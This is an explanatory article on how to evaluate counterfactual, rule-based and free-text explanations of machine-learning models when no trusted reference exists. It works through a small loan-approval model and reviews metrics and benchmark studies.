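# Evaluating counterfactual, rule-based and natural-language explanations of models without a trusted reference

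## What are these explanations, and why is there usually no trusted reference?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the decisions of automated systems understandable to people. Lenders, hospitals and courts use these systems to score loan applications, support diagnoses and estimate the risk of reoffending. The systems with the best results are often too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. An explanation method gives a short explanation of one decision, which may be a changed input that would have led to a different decision, a rule that the decision follows, or a few sentences of text.

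Many such methods exist, and two of them often explain the same decision differently. The correct explanation, which most of the literature calls the "ground truth", is rarely known, so evaluators usually can't choose between the two simply by comparing them with it and need another way to judge their quality.

### The model as a function

For testing purposes, a model is a function that assigns one output to every possible input. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) defines this for inputs made up of features, each with its own set of possible values. Every combination of values is a point in the feature space, and a classifier maps each point to one class from a fixed list. The definition doesn't depend on how the model is built, so a neural network, a decision tree and a printed table of answers are the same function if they give the same output for every input. Language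 models also fit this description, with texts in place of features, though they have too many possible inputs to list.

An invented loan model is small enough to list completely. Income ranges from 1 to 4, open debts range from 0 to 3, and the applicant either has a guarantor or does not, so there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 possible inputs. The model approves an applicant if income is at least 3 and the applicant also has a guarantor or at most 1 open debt.

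| | Debts 0 or 1 | Debts 2 or 3, guarantor | Debts 2 or 3, no guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 3 or 4 | approve (8 inputs) | approve (4) | refuse (4) |
| Income 1 or 2 | refuse (8) | refuse (4) | refuse (4) |

The model approves 12 of the 32 possible inputs and refuses 20. The case to explain is its refusal of an applicant with income 2, debts 2 and no guarantor. Anyone can check a claim about this refusal by going through all 32 inputs, which is not possible with larger models.

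### Counterfactuals, rules and free text

A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that is claimed to get a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactuals as explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In its example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and says that £45,000 would have been enough. Under the paper's definition, a counterfactual states which variables take new values, holds the others constant and gives the new output. Ideally the change is as small as possible. For the loan applicant with income 2, debts 2 and no guarantor, a correct counterfactual is income 3 and debts 1, still without a guarantor. Both changes are necessary because the model refuses income 3 with debts 2 and income 2 with debts 1.

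A rule is a set of conditions that the case at hand meets and that, so the explanation claims, lead to the decision. "If income is at most 2, refuse" is a correct rule for the applicant. Sixteen inputs meet the condition and the model refuses all sixteen, so the rule has no exceptions, which makes it a sufficient rule. Marques-Silva gives the formal version. Let *v* be the applicant's input, *S* a set of features and κ the model. Fixing the features in *S* is sufficient if

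for every possible input *x*: if *x* agrees with *v* on all features in *S*, then κ(*x*) = κ(*v*).

*S* is an abductive explanation if removing any one feature from it would break this condition. Income alone qualifies here, since the model refuses all eight inputs with income 2. The rule above is slightly broader than the formal definition because it covers a range of incomes, while the definition fixes income at the applicant's own value. Other methods accept rules with a few exceptions.

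A free-text explanation is a statement in ordinary language of why the model gave its output. For the applicant it could read: "The model refused because the income is too low; at this income, neither fewer debts nor a guarantor would have helped." Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes systems that write the text before, after or together with the answer, and notes that the text may contain information that was not in the input. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, does not count text that merely puts another explanation into words as free text, and recommends testing the underlying explanation instead. The sentence about the applicant is close to the borderline, because it is precise enough to translate back into a rule. A system could also have written "weak overall financial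 profile", and it is much less obvious what would make that false.

All three forms differ from feature attribution, the most studied kind of explanation, which gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. SHAP starts from the model's average output, fixes the applicant's features one after another, and scores each feature by its average effect over all possible orders. If approval counts as 1, refusal as 0 and all 32 inputs are equally likely, the applicant's income gets a score of −5/24, and debts and guarantor get −2/24 each. Together they account for the drop from the average of 12/32 to the refusal at 0. The scores reasonably rank income first, but they do not show what the applicant should change or the conditions under which the model always refuses.

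### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be good in two senses that have little to do with each other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. (For counterfactuals the word plausibility has another meaning. There it concerns how realistic the changed input is, which Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes as lying in a dense region of the data.)

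Suppose an experienced credit officer looks at the refused application and writes, "Two open debts are too many on this income. Pay them off and apply again." Most readers would accept this explanation, but it is wrong about the model, which refuses income 2 even with no debts. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a case with higher stakes, in which a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

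Even if people work better with the explanations, that doesn't show the explanations are accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the model works.

A human-written explanation can therefore serve as a reference only for plausibility. To judge whether an explanation is faithful, people would already have to understand the model, and then they would not need the explanation. Human annotators also explain what the answer should be and why. A faithful explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and the annotators' reasons don't explain those mistakes. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and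 colleagues (2026) describe a hate speech benchmark in which annotators mark the words that justify their own decision, and explanations are scored by their overlap with those marks. If a model relies on something no sensible person would rely on, a truthful explanation of it gets a low score. Dembinsky and colleagues list this among the known defects of human-annotated references.

There is also some direct evidence that an explanation can be convincing without being accurate. Sun compared three kinds of explanation that highlight parts of the input text. Highlighting pairs of related phrases did best on most properties, but there was a trade-off between agreement with human annotators and one measure of faithfulness, how much the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are missing. For language models that explain themselves, *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that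 research has favoured convincing explanations over accurate ones, and suggests that training on human feedback may contribute to this. That suggestion is reasonable, since people can reward only what they can judge, but the paper offers an argument rather than experimental evidence.

### Why a reference is usually missing

There is usually no trusted reference because nobody can look up a model's reasons. Sun writes that the decision process of language models is not directly observable, so researchers currently test faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions. The owner of a neural network can read every number in it, but Wachter and colleagues pointed out that its internal state can consist of millions of interdependent variables, which a layperson could not reason about even with full access. Jacovi and Goldberg add the harder problem that nobody knows in advance which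 of a model's decisions correspond to concepts people have words for.

The outputs do not fully close this gap. Suppose the lender replaces the loan model's formula with a stored table of 32 answers. Every decision stays the same, but the program no longer compares anyone's income with 3, so it is unclear whether "the income is too low" is still a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests assume that models with the same predictions reason in the same way; Dembinsky and colleagues reject this assumption. Treating the model as a function avoids the dispute for rules and counterfactuals, because they are claims about inputs and outputs and hold equally for the table and the formula. Free-text explanations often also describe the model's process, for instance by saying that it weighed debts against income, and outputs are at best indirect evidence for such claims.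 *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) describes how someone can exploit this gap by swapping in a model with identical predictions that leads explanation methods to produce false explanations and evaluation methods to rate them highly.

Even complete knowledge of the model would not yield a single right answer, because several different explanations can be correct. The rule "if debts are at least 2 and there is no guarantor, refuse" is another sufficient rule that covers the loan applicant. The model refuses all eight inputs that meet these conditions. This rule shares no features with "income at most 2", so an evaluator who used the income rule as the reference would give it no marks for overlap, although it contains nothing false. Raising income to 3 and adding a guarantor, with debts unchanged, is also another counterfactual.

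Correct explanations are easy to overlook, so a reference can be incomplete even when specialists write it for a model with four features that they can see in full. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) uses a textbook decision tree that predicts whether someone reads or skips a text posted online. The tree predicts "skips" for long texts. For short ones, it predicts "reads" if the thread is new or the author is known. For a short text in a new thread by a known author, Ignatiev and colleagues give "short and new" as the abductive explanation and conclude, by inspecting the tree, that it is the only one. But "short and by a known author" also guarantees the prediction, and neither condition can be dropped, so it is a second abductive explanation. The error does not affect the paper's general results.

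The variety is greater on realistic models, and Stefanowski reports that even very similar methods generate counterfactuals that change different features. Some variety is harmful. Explanations with similar fidelity scores (a measure of agreement with the model's predictions) can be inconsistent with each other or misleading, according to *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), which constructs cases where the correct explanation is known.

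What counts as a good explanation also depends on the question. Ignatiev and colleagues distinguish "Why did I get the loan?", which is answered by conditions that suffice for the decision, from "Why didn't I get the loan?", which is answered by a change that would have led to the opposite decision. For the refused applicant, "income at most 2" gives the conditions behind the refusal, but it isn't advice, because an applicant who raises income to 3 and changes nothing else is refused again. A rule that correctly describes the refusal therefore cannot serve as the reference for a counterfactual.

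*Explainable AI* (2017) reports that most social scientists who study everyday explanation take every why-question to have the form "Why P rather than Q?", with Q often left unspoken. If the applicant has in mind a neighbour with income 3, debts 2 and a guarantor, whom the model approved, the relevant differences are income and the guarantor. If the comparison is with a colleague who has income 4, no debts and no guarantor, the differences are income and debts. People also rarely expect the complete cause of an event, according to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017); they want a selection from it. The right selection depends on the purpose. Wachter and colleagues name three purposes for a person facing a decision: understanding it, contesting it, and getting a different result next time. For the third purpose, a counterfactual that requires a guarantor is useless to someone who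 knows nobody willing to be one, even if the change looks small.

Researchers who still need a reference have used substitutes. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examines these for feature attribution. Some researchers choose one reference per input, such as the region of a photograph that shows the object, and use it for every model they test. But the correct explanation can change with the model, even if the decision stays the same. In the loan example, if the lender switched to a model that approves everyone with at most one debt, the new model would still refuse the same applicant, but "income at most 2" would no longer explain the refusal.

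Other researchers compare the explanations for all of a model's inputs with a single reference, typically the coefficients of a linear model. Rawal and colleagues give the example of a model with coefficients 0.7 and 0.3. Under the usual agreement measures, every explanation that ranks the first feature above the second and makes both positive gets the same score. The scores would also be the same if the model's coefficients were 0.99 and 0.01, where the second feature hardly matters, or 0.99 and 0.98, where it matters almost as much as the first. Such a reference is too coarse to distinguish a good explanation from a mediocre one, even when everyone accepts it.

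### How much the literature offers for each form

Dembinsky and colleagues show that researchers have spread their efforts unevenly. They went through 1,459 papers, kept the 362 that proposed an evaluation metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups by how they work. They included only metrics that can be computed without a user study. For each group, they list the forms of explanation for which the literature directly supports using the metrics, and those to which they think the metrics could be adapted. Rules mostly fall under surrogates, which are readable models, such as rule sets or decision trees, that imitate the original. Counterfactuals share a category with other explanations by example.

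| Form of explanation | Groups with direct support | Including those judged adaptable |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 25 | 25 |
| Examples, including counterfactuals | 15 | 25 |
| Surrogates, including rule sets | 11 | 21 |
| Natural language | 2 | 17 |

The figure for natural language is very low, and no group is specific to that form. The figure is also somewhat dated, because the database search ended on 15 January 2025 and Sun cites many newer tests for free text. The reviewers judged which groups are adaptable, and they say that nobody has yet validated these uses.

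Only two of the 41 groups rely on a known answer. One uses data with annotated or constructed explanations, and the other uses a model simple enough to read. The first is the most popular group, with 119 references, but it includes the human annotations whose limits are described above. Neither group is aimed at surrogates. The reviewers think this is probably because a single correct surrogate is hard to define when several equivalent ones may exist.

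For example, two rule sets that have no rules in common both reproduce all 32 of the loan model's decisions. The first approves applicants with income of at least 3 and at most one debt, approves those with income of at least 3 and a guarantor, and refuses everybody else. The second refuses applicants with income of at most 2, refuses those with two or more debts and no guarantor, and approves everybody else.

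## What makes a counterfactual explanation good?

Anyone who can query the loan model can check a counterfactual for the refused applicant (income 2, debts 2, no guarantor) by submitting the changed input. For a method that generates counterfactuals, the usual score is the share that pass:

validity = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′) = y*]

Here N is the number of people whose decisions the method explains, x′ is each person's counterfactual, f is the model and y* is the decision they want. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to benchmark 27 methods. Validity is a fact about the model, and testing it assumes only that the tested model is the one that will make the decision.

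The applicant has 12 valid counterfactuals, one for each input that the loan model approves. One of them is income 4, no debts and a guarantor, which goes far beyond what approval requires. A few more queries can show this. For example, the model still approves the applicant without the guarantor, so that change was unnecessary. If a counterfactual changes k features, testing every way to keep some of the changes and drop the others takes 2ᵏ − 2 queries, which is 2 for two features and 1,022 for ten.

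Both counterfactuals already described pass this test, since neither contains an unnecessary change. One is income 3 with debts 1 (the debt option), and the other is income 3 with a guarantor (the guarantor option). The remaining criteria are meant to determine which is better, and most of them have little to do with the model.

Researchers often compute those other criteria on valid counterfactuals only, which makes a method that rarely succeeds look better than it is. *Multi-SpaCE* (2025) gives the example of Glacier, a time-series method that has a good proximity score of 0.42 on one dataset even though 83% of its counterfactuals there are invalid. In Ahmed and colleagues' results for a linear model of reoffending, the method with the smallest average distance found a valid counterfactual for only 10% of cases. *Multi-SpaCE* therefore treats validity as a constraint rather than one score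 among several. This is clearly right for an explanation, because an invalid counterfactual is a false statement about the model, however close or realistic it is.

### Distance and number of changes

Proximity is the distance between the original input x and the counterfactual x′. Three common versions, for d features, are:

L1 = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

L2 = √( Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

Gower = (1/d) Σ δᵢ

In the Gower distance, δᵢ for a numerical feature is the size of the change divided by the feature's range. For a categorical feature it is 1 if the value changes and 0 if it doesn't. Income and debts both have a range of 3, so the debt option has a Gower distance of (1/3 + 1/3 + 0)/3 = 0.22 and the guarantor option has (1/3 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.44.

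Recent work handles mixed data in other ways. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) combines a Euclidean distance for numerical features with a count of changed categories, weighted by the number of features of each kind. *FlowCF* (2026) reports the two kinds separately. Its proximity score divides the change in each numerical feature by that feature's standard deviation, then averages over the numerical features alone. If all 32 loan inputs are equally common, income and debts each have a standard deviation of 1.12, and the two options compare as follows.

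| Measure | Debt option | Guarantor option |
|---|---|---|
| Changed features | 2 | 2 |
| L1 | 2 | 2 |
| L2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Gower | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Standardised distance, numerical features only | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The options tie on L1 and L2. The debt option has the smaller Gower distance, and the guarantor option has the smaller distance on the last measure, which leaves out the guarantor because it isn't a number. *FlowCF* lists changed categories in a separate column, so a careful reader can see the added guarantor, but a ranking by distance alone would miss it. The tie on L1 also depends on the units. If the lender recorded debts in pounds, at £5,000 a debt, the debt option would have an L1 distance of 5,001 and the guarantor option would stay at 2.

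Each distance measure is an assumption about how much effort a change takes, and nothing in the model shows which measure is correct. Under Gower distance, finding a guarantor is as hard as moving from the lowest income to the highest, which may be true for one applicant but absurd for another whose parents have already offered. So proximity, though computed from two inputs, is meant to capture how hard the change would be for the user.

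Sparsity is the number of features that change, Σ 1[xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ], sometimes divided by d. Ahmed and colleagues justify it by arguing that changes to fewer features are easier to understand and carry out. This reason again concerns the user, and it assumes that every change is equally hard and that features can change independently. In the loan example, both options change two features and no valid counterfactual changes fewer, so sparsity cannot separate them. Data formats can also distort the count, since many programs store a category as one column per possible value, and changing one category then alters two columns.

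### Realism, actionability, diversity and stability

Ahmed and colleagues measure realism, or plausibility in the sense used for counterfactuals, as the average distance from the counterfactual to its k nearest records in the training data:

(1/k) Σ ‖x′ − zⱼ‖

where z₁ to zₖ are those records and lower is better. Furman and colleagues instead fit a statistical model to the data and report how probable the counterfactual is under it. A related measure, discriminative power, is the share of the k nearest records that the model places in the same class as the counterfactual. It is one of the criteria that Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, use for their ensemble.

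All these measures assume that past records show what is possible. In *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) class them as criteria that depend on the data, separate from general criteria such as closeness and from criteria that depend on the user. A lender that has rarely dealt with guarantors will have few records near the guarantor option, so these measures will make it look unrealistic even for an applicant whose parent is willing to be the guarantor.

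Actionability concerns only the user. An actionable counterfactual leaves a list of fixed features unchanged (x′ᵢ = xᵢ) and changes some others only in the direction that is possible, so age, for instance, cannot fall. Somebody has to choose these restrictions, and the results are only as good as those choices. In the reoffending data, Ahmed and colleagues fix age group, race and sex but let criminal history change, although nobody can reduce the number of their past offences. Laugel and colleagues describe a stricter version that also respects cause and effect between features. For example, the loan applicant might take a second job and use the wages to repay a debt, so one action changes two features. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) points to the general difficulty of a gap between a model's features and the actions open to people.

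Diversity applies to a set of counterfactuals c₁ to cₘ offered together. A common formula is the average distance between pairs:

2/(m(m − 1)) Σ ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖, summed over all pairs i < j

A diverse set of counterfactuals is useful because nobody knows the user's preferences, and several routes let the user choose. Laugel and colleagues found that some methods spread counterfactuals across the feature space, others vary the actions required, and others vary the balance between criteria. The debt option and the guarantor option give real variety, while income 3 with debts 1 and income 3 with debts 0 would be nearly the same advice.

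Stability means that similar people get similar counterfactuals. Stępka and colleagues measure its opposite, instability, as the distance between x′ and the counterfactual for the record closest to x. This mainly tests the explanation method, and the lowest value isn't always right. Someone who matches the loan applicant but already has a guarantor needs only income 3 and can keep both debts. If the applicant gets the debt option, the two people get different but correct advice.

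A counterfactual can also fail over time, because the lender may retrain the model while an applicant spends a year following it. Ahmed and colleagues define future validity as the share of counterfactuals that succeed under both the present model and the later one, and they test it by training the later model on a different version of a German credit dataset. If the loan model's threshold rose to income 4, the debt option would fail, but income 4 with no debts would still succeed. Future validity concerns a model that does not exist yet, so any test of it requires a guess about how the data will change.

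### Why the criteria conflict

Some criteria conflict for geometric reasons. The closest valid counterfactual lies just across the boundary between refusal and approval, where the model still refuses many neighbouring inputs. Discriminative power and future validity both improve with distance from that boundary, so they conflict with proximity. Sparsity can also conflict with proximity, depending on the distance metric. Suppose a model approves anyone whose two scores add up to at least 2, and an applicant has 0 on both. Raising one score to 2 changes one feature and gives an L2 distance of 2, while raising both scores to 1 changes two features but gives an L2 distance of about 1.41. Under L1, both options are at a distance of 2, so the conflict disappears.

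That dependence on the distance may explain why reports differ on whether sparsity and closeness conflict. Laugel and colleagues say they often do, but *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025), which compares 8 algorithms on 140 datasets, found that the sparser methods also produced closer counterfactuals. It also found that greater diversity often meant less realism, especially where features depend strongly on each other and leave little room for varied changes.

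The next table compares three methods that Ahmed and colleagues tested on credit data with a linear model. All three produced a valid counterfactual for every applicant, but their scores on other criteria differ widely, and each method has the best score on one criterion.

| Method | Changed features (of 20) | L2 distance | Distance to 5 nearest training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoGS | 1.00 | 0.331 | 0.335 |
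| Wachter | 7.72 | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| CFVAE | 12.82 | 2.137 | 0.026 |

CoGS changes one feature per applicant. The Wachter method makes the smallest overall change but spreads it over nearly eight features. CFVAE stays closest to real records but changes most of the application. Furman and colleagues, who compared 14 methods on 18 datasets, also found that no method was best on everything. DiCE and CEGP changed the fewest features, CADEX and Wachter stayed closest to the original, and PPCEF and CCHVAE combined near-perfect validity with strong realism.

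Diversity also has a drawback, since more varied counterfactuals can lie further from the original input, but the evidence is less consistent. Ahmed and colleagues compared four methods that generate sets of counterfactuals for a neural network trained on German credit data. Methods that produced more varied sets also produced counterfactuals further from the applicant. DiCE's sets were the most varied, with a distance of 1.07 between counterfactuals and 1.10 from the applicant, while Diverse Dist.'s were the least varied, with distances of 0.26 and 0.23. With a linear model, the most varied sets were the closest to the applicant, but the method that produced them succeeded in only 38% of attempts.

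### Winning on one's own criteria

Stefanowski argues that there are no clear guidelines for judging counterfactuals beyond checking validity. Many methods search for a counterfactual by minimising a formula that already includes particular criteria. Studies that introduce a new method generally report that it beats older ones on selected measures. Stefanowski concludes from the available experiments that no single method is best, and compares explainable AI to an earlier period in machine learning, when a stream of new classifiers gave an "illusion of progress".

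*Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) presents a method designed to produce realistic series. On one standard dataset, its counterfactuals score better on realism than those of two older methods but are farther from the original. Their realism score, a distance that allows for shifts in timing, is 0.19, against 1.42 and 2.40 for the older methods (lower is better). Their L1 distance from the original is 9.87, against 4.06 and 1.50. The new method's counterfactuals are also always valid, while those of the older methods are valid in at most 36% of cases. But the three methods have nearly the same outlier scores, another measure of realism (1.000, 0.987 and 0.984), so the size of the improvement in realism depends heavily on the measure.

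*PAR* (2026) calculates realism with a separate statistical model for each method's version of the data. The older methods use raw features, while the new one uses features grouped into intervals. A low score therefore shows that a counterfactual is typical of its own method's version of the data, so scores are hard to compare between methods.

People who design independent benchmarks also have to choose measures. Furman and colleagues estimate realism with a normalizing flow, a type of neural network that learns how probable each input is. PPCEF, one of the methods with the best realism in their results, also uses a normalizing flow to search for probable counterfactuals. Two of the benchmark's four authors helped develop PPCEF. The result may well be correct, but a measure of realism that doesn't use a normalizing flow would be a stronger test.

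Keane and colleagues surveyed 100 counterfactual methods in 2021, identified five deficits in how researchers evaluated them, and called for standard benchmarks. Benchmarks from 2026 partly answer that call. Furman and colleagues run every method on the same data splits and the same models. Ahmed and colleagues also check whether each method, once added to their software, reproduces the main claims of its original paper. Using the same conditions makes the scores comparable, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each criterion.

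### Selecting a compromise

The way a method combines its criteria often implicitly decides which counterfactuals count as good. Laugel and colleagues tested this step with two criteria, closeness to the original input and location in a dense region of the data. They optimised each criterion alone, optimised a weighted sum of the two, and optimised one while keeping the other within a limit. For the same input, the resulting counterfactuals were scattered across the data, near different parts of the model's decision boundary. They write that researchers rarely justify how they combine criteria.

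Stępka and colleagues propose making the choice explicit and leaving generation to existing methods. Their ensemble runs nine methods on the same input and discards any counterfactuals that are invalid or change a fixed feature. It then discards every counterfactual for which another is at least as good on all criteria and better on at least one. The remaining counterfactuals form the Pareto front. Finally, the ensemble combines the best value on each criterion among them into an ideal point and selects the counterfactual nearest to that point.

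The loan model is small enough to do this by hand with two criteria, Gower distance and discriminative power. For discriminative power, the neighbours are all inputs that differ by one step in one feature.

| Counterfactual | Gower distance | Neighbours the model approves |
|---|---|---|
| Income 3, debts 1 (debt option) | 0.22 | 3 of 5 |
| Income 3, debts 0 | 0.33 | 3 of 4 |
| Income 4, debts 1 | 0.33 | 3 of 4 |
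| Income 4, debts 0 | 0.44 | 3 of 3 |
| Income 3, debts 2, guarantor (guarantor option) | 0.44 | 3 of 5 |

The debt option dominates the guarantor option, since it is closer and has the same share of approved neighbours. The seven valid counterfactuals missing from the table are also dominated, so the first four rows form the Pareto front. The ideal point is a distance of 0.22 with every neighbour approved, and no counterfactual reaches it. If both criteria are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 on the front, the debt option and income 4 with no debts are each at a Euclidean distance of 1 from the ideal point. The middle two options are each at 0.80, so they tie for selection.

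That outcome changes with the distance measure and the scaling. With Manhattan distance, which adds the shortfalls, the middle two score 1.13, worse than both extremes. If the criteria are rescaled over all twelve valid counterfactuals instead of the four on the front, income 4 with no debts has the best Euclidean score. Whether the guarantor option is removed also depends on the choice of criteria. With the numerical distance from *FlowCF* instead of Gower, that option would be the closest counterfactual and would stay on the front. Dominance is therefore objective only once someone has fixed the criteria, although Stępka and colleagues call it a fully objective filter.

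They tested the ensemble on neural networks, using four datasets about income, credit and reoffending. For one person in the income data, the nine methods produced 82 counterfactuals. Five were invalid, and another 18 changed the person's race, sex or native country. Discarding these left 59, and removing dominated counterfactuals left 13. From those, the ideal-point method selected one that changed a single feature, raising capital gains from 0 to $17,327. This suggestion is formally actionable, but it is not much use as advice to a 24-year-old working 30 hours a week.

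The ensemble was the only approach that always found an actionable counterfactual across the four datasets. It rarely came first on a single measure, but it had the best average rank over seven measures on every dataset. The best version's average rank was between 1.86 and 2.14, compared with 2.71 to 3.00 for the best single method. Choosing at random from the same nine methods did worse, so the selection step helps. One drawback is that the ensemble's counterfactuals changed about six features on average in the German credit data, while DiCE's changed about two.

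The ranking is less impressive than it looks, because the ensemble is also judged largely on its own criteria. It selects counterfactuals using three of the seven measures (proximity, distance to real records and discriminative power). Its filter and its nine sources directly help it on two more, actionability and the share of people who get a counterfactual at all. Only sparsity and instability are independent tests. On the income data, the ensemble does well on instability but changes more features than several single methods.

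Stępka and colleagues also simulated users who weigh the three selection criteria differently. On the income data, the ensemble's counterfactuals were the best choice under about 85% of the weightings, and the exceptions were mainly weightings that strongly favored one criterion. But the simulated users chose by these three criteria alone, and the researchers leave it to future work to test whether people make such trade-offs at all.

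Laugel and colleagues doubt that a single compromise is the right goal, since it may satisfy several criteria a little and none fully. They would rather show a few different counterfactuals and let the user choose, and they cite an experiment in which showing several explanations improved both understanding and satisfaction. Stępka and colleagues, however, cite research on choice overload, which found that people decide worse when they have too many options. The two positions are compatible if the set is small. For the loan applicant, showing both the debt option and the guarantor option avoids guessing which change is easier.

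### Do the measures track what people value?

In their 2021 survey of counterfactual methods, Keane and colleagues found user tests for only 21% of the methods, and only 7% had a test that compared different algorithms.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven standard measures with ratings by 167 people. The participants rated 85 valid counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for understandability, satisfaction and three other qualities, and each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Across all the data, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating, and the correlation was weak (0.31). The trust score compares a counterfactual's distance to records of its new class with its distance to other classes. The other six measures, including sparsity and L1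 distance, had correlations below 0.1.

The overall figures combine datasets with opposite patterns. For mushrooms, several measures correlated negatively with the ratings, down to −0.64. For obesity, the correlations were mostly positive, and for heart disease there was no clear relationship. Liedeker and colleagues interpret this as a preference for small changes in the mushroom data and for fuller explanations in the obesity data. The questionnaire coded the most favourable answer as 1 and the least favourable as 4, so their interpretation holds only if the scale was reversed before the analysis. With either coding, the correlations for mushrooms and obesity run in opposite directions, which is enough to show that no measure works as a general substitute for people's judgement.

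Combining measures didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven measures with five types of prediction model. Most predictions were worse than guessing the average rating. For satisfaction in the heart disease data, the best combination used three measures and explained a third of the variation, and adding more measures made the predictions worse. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations. All the counterfactuals came from one method already designed to produce close, realistic ones, which probably narrowed the differences that participants could react to.

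Another approach is to learn people's ratings directly. Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, built a dataset called CounterEval from 30 scenarios, each with a person's situation and a suggested change. They started from the output of counterfactual algorithms and altered some of it to widen the range of quality. They had 206 people rate all the scenarios on eight scales: overall satisfaction, feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, understandability, fairness and complexity. They then removed 10 unreliable respondents and averaged the remaining answers. Most of the scales correlated with each other, so people seem to judge an explanation largely as a whole. Domnich (2025), in *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI*, describes an analysis that predicts satisfaction from the other ratings,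 but those ratings also have to come from people.

Domnich and colleagues then asked language models to predict whether the average rating was low, medium or high. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4 was right 63% of the time without training on the ratings, and two Llama models reached 85% after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). These models are several generations old, and a current one might well do better without training.

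The 85% figure comes from an easy version of the test, in which the models had already seen the same scenarios with ratings on other scales. Because the scales correlate, those ratings reveal part of the answer. On six scenarios that the models had not seen, the best result was 59% before fine-tuning and 81% after. Accuracy also varied between scales, which the average does not show. The largest Llama model predicted understandability perfectly on the new scenarios, but the researchers had written every scenario to be easy to understand, so there was little variation to predict. On trust, it scored 50% both before and after fine-tuning.

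The trust scale comes closest to being about the model, since it measures whether people believe that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome. If the counterfactual is about a real model, querying the model shows whether they would. The raters had no model to query and judged the text, which in some cases no longer matched what an algorithm had produced. A perfect predictor of their ratings would therefore be a good measure of how convincing counterfactuals are, but it would not measure faithfulness.

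Dembinsky and colleagues note that when an explanation looks odd, people cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Suppose a programming error made the loan model approve applicants with income 2 and three debts. The counterfactual "take on another debt" would then be valid, sparse and close to the original input, and it would reveal the error. Most people would presumably rate it very badly, and so would a model trained on their ratings. The credit officer's mistaken advice to pay off both debts would probably get a high rating. Domnich and colleagues warn that developers could tune explanations to score well with a model that predicts human ratings without making them more useful to people.

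## How can a rule be checked against the model it describes?

Checking a counterfactual takes one query, but a rule covers every input that meets its conditions, and any of those inputs could be an exception.

Suppose an explanation method gives the refused loan applicant (income 2, debts 2, no guarantor) the rule "if debts are at least 2, refuse". Sixteen of the 32 possible inputs match this debts rule. The model refuses 12 of them and approves the other four, which have an income of 3 or 4 and a guarantor. The income rule, "if income is at most 2, refuse", also matches 16 inputs, and the model refuses all of them. The two rules are equally short and both fit the applicant, so one can tell that the debts rule is wrong only by checking the model's decisions on other inputs.

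### Precision, coverage, length and fidelity

Precision is the share of matching inputs that get the stated decision, and coverage is the share of all inputs that match. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, write both as averages:

prec(A) = E[ 1[f(z) = f(x)] ], where z comes from D and matches the rule A

cov(A) = E[ A(z) ], where z comes from D

Here x is the case to explain, f is the model, A(z) is 1 if z meets the rule's conditions and 0 otherwise, and D is the distribution the evaluator draws inputs from. The next table lists the scores of six rules for the loan applicant, with all 32 inputs equally likely. Each rule predicts refusal.

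| Conditions | Length | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (refuse everyone) | 0 | 62.5% | 100% |
| Debts at least 2 | 1 | 75% | 50% |
| Income at most 2 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Debts at least 2, no guarantor | 2 | 100% | 25% |
| Income at most 2, debts at least 2 | 2 | 100% | 25% |
| Income 2, debts 2, no guarantor | 3 | 100% | 3% |

A rule can have perfect precision without being informative. The last rule only repeats the application. The fifth has no exceptions, but its debts condition is redundant and could mislead a reader into thinking, like the credit officer, that paying off debts would help. A rule can also have high precision simply because the model nearly always makes the same decision. If a lender refuses 95% of applicants, "if the application arrived on a Tuesday, refuse" has a precision of about 95%, even if the model ignores the date.

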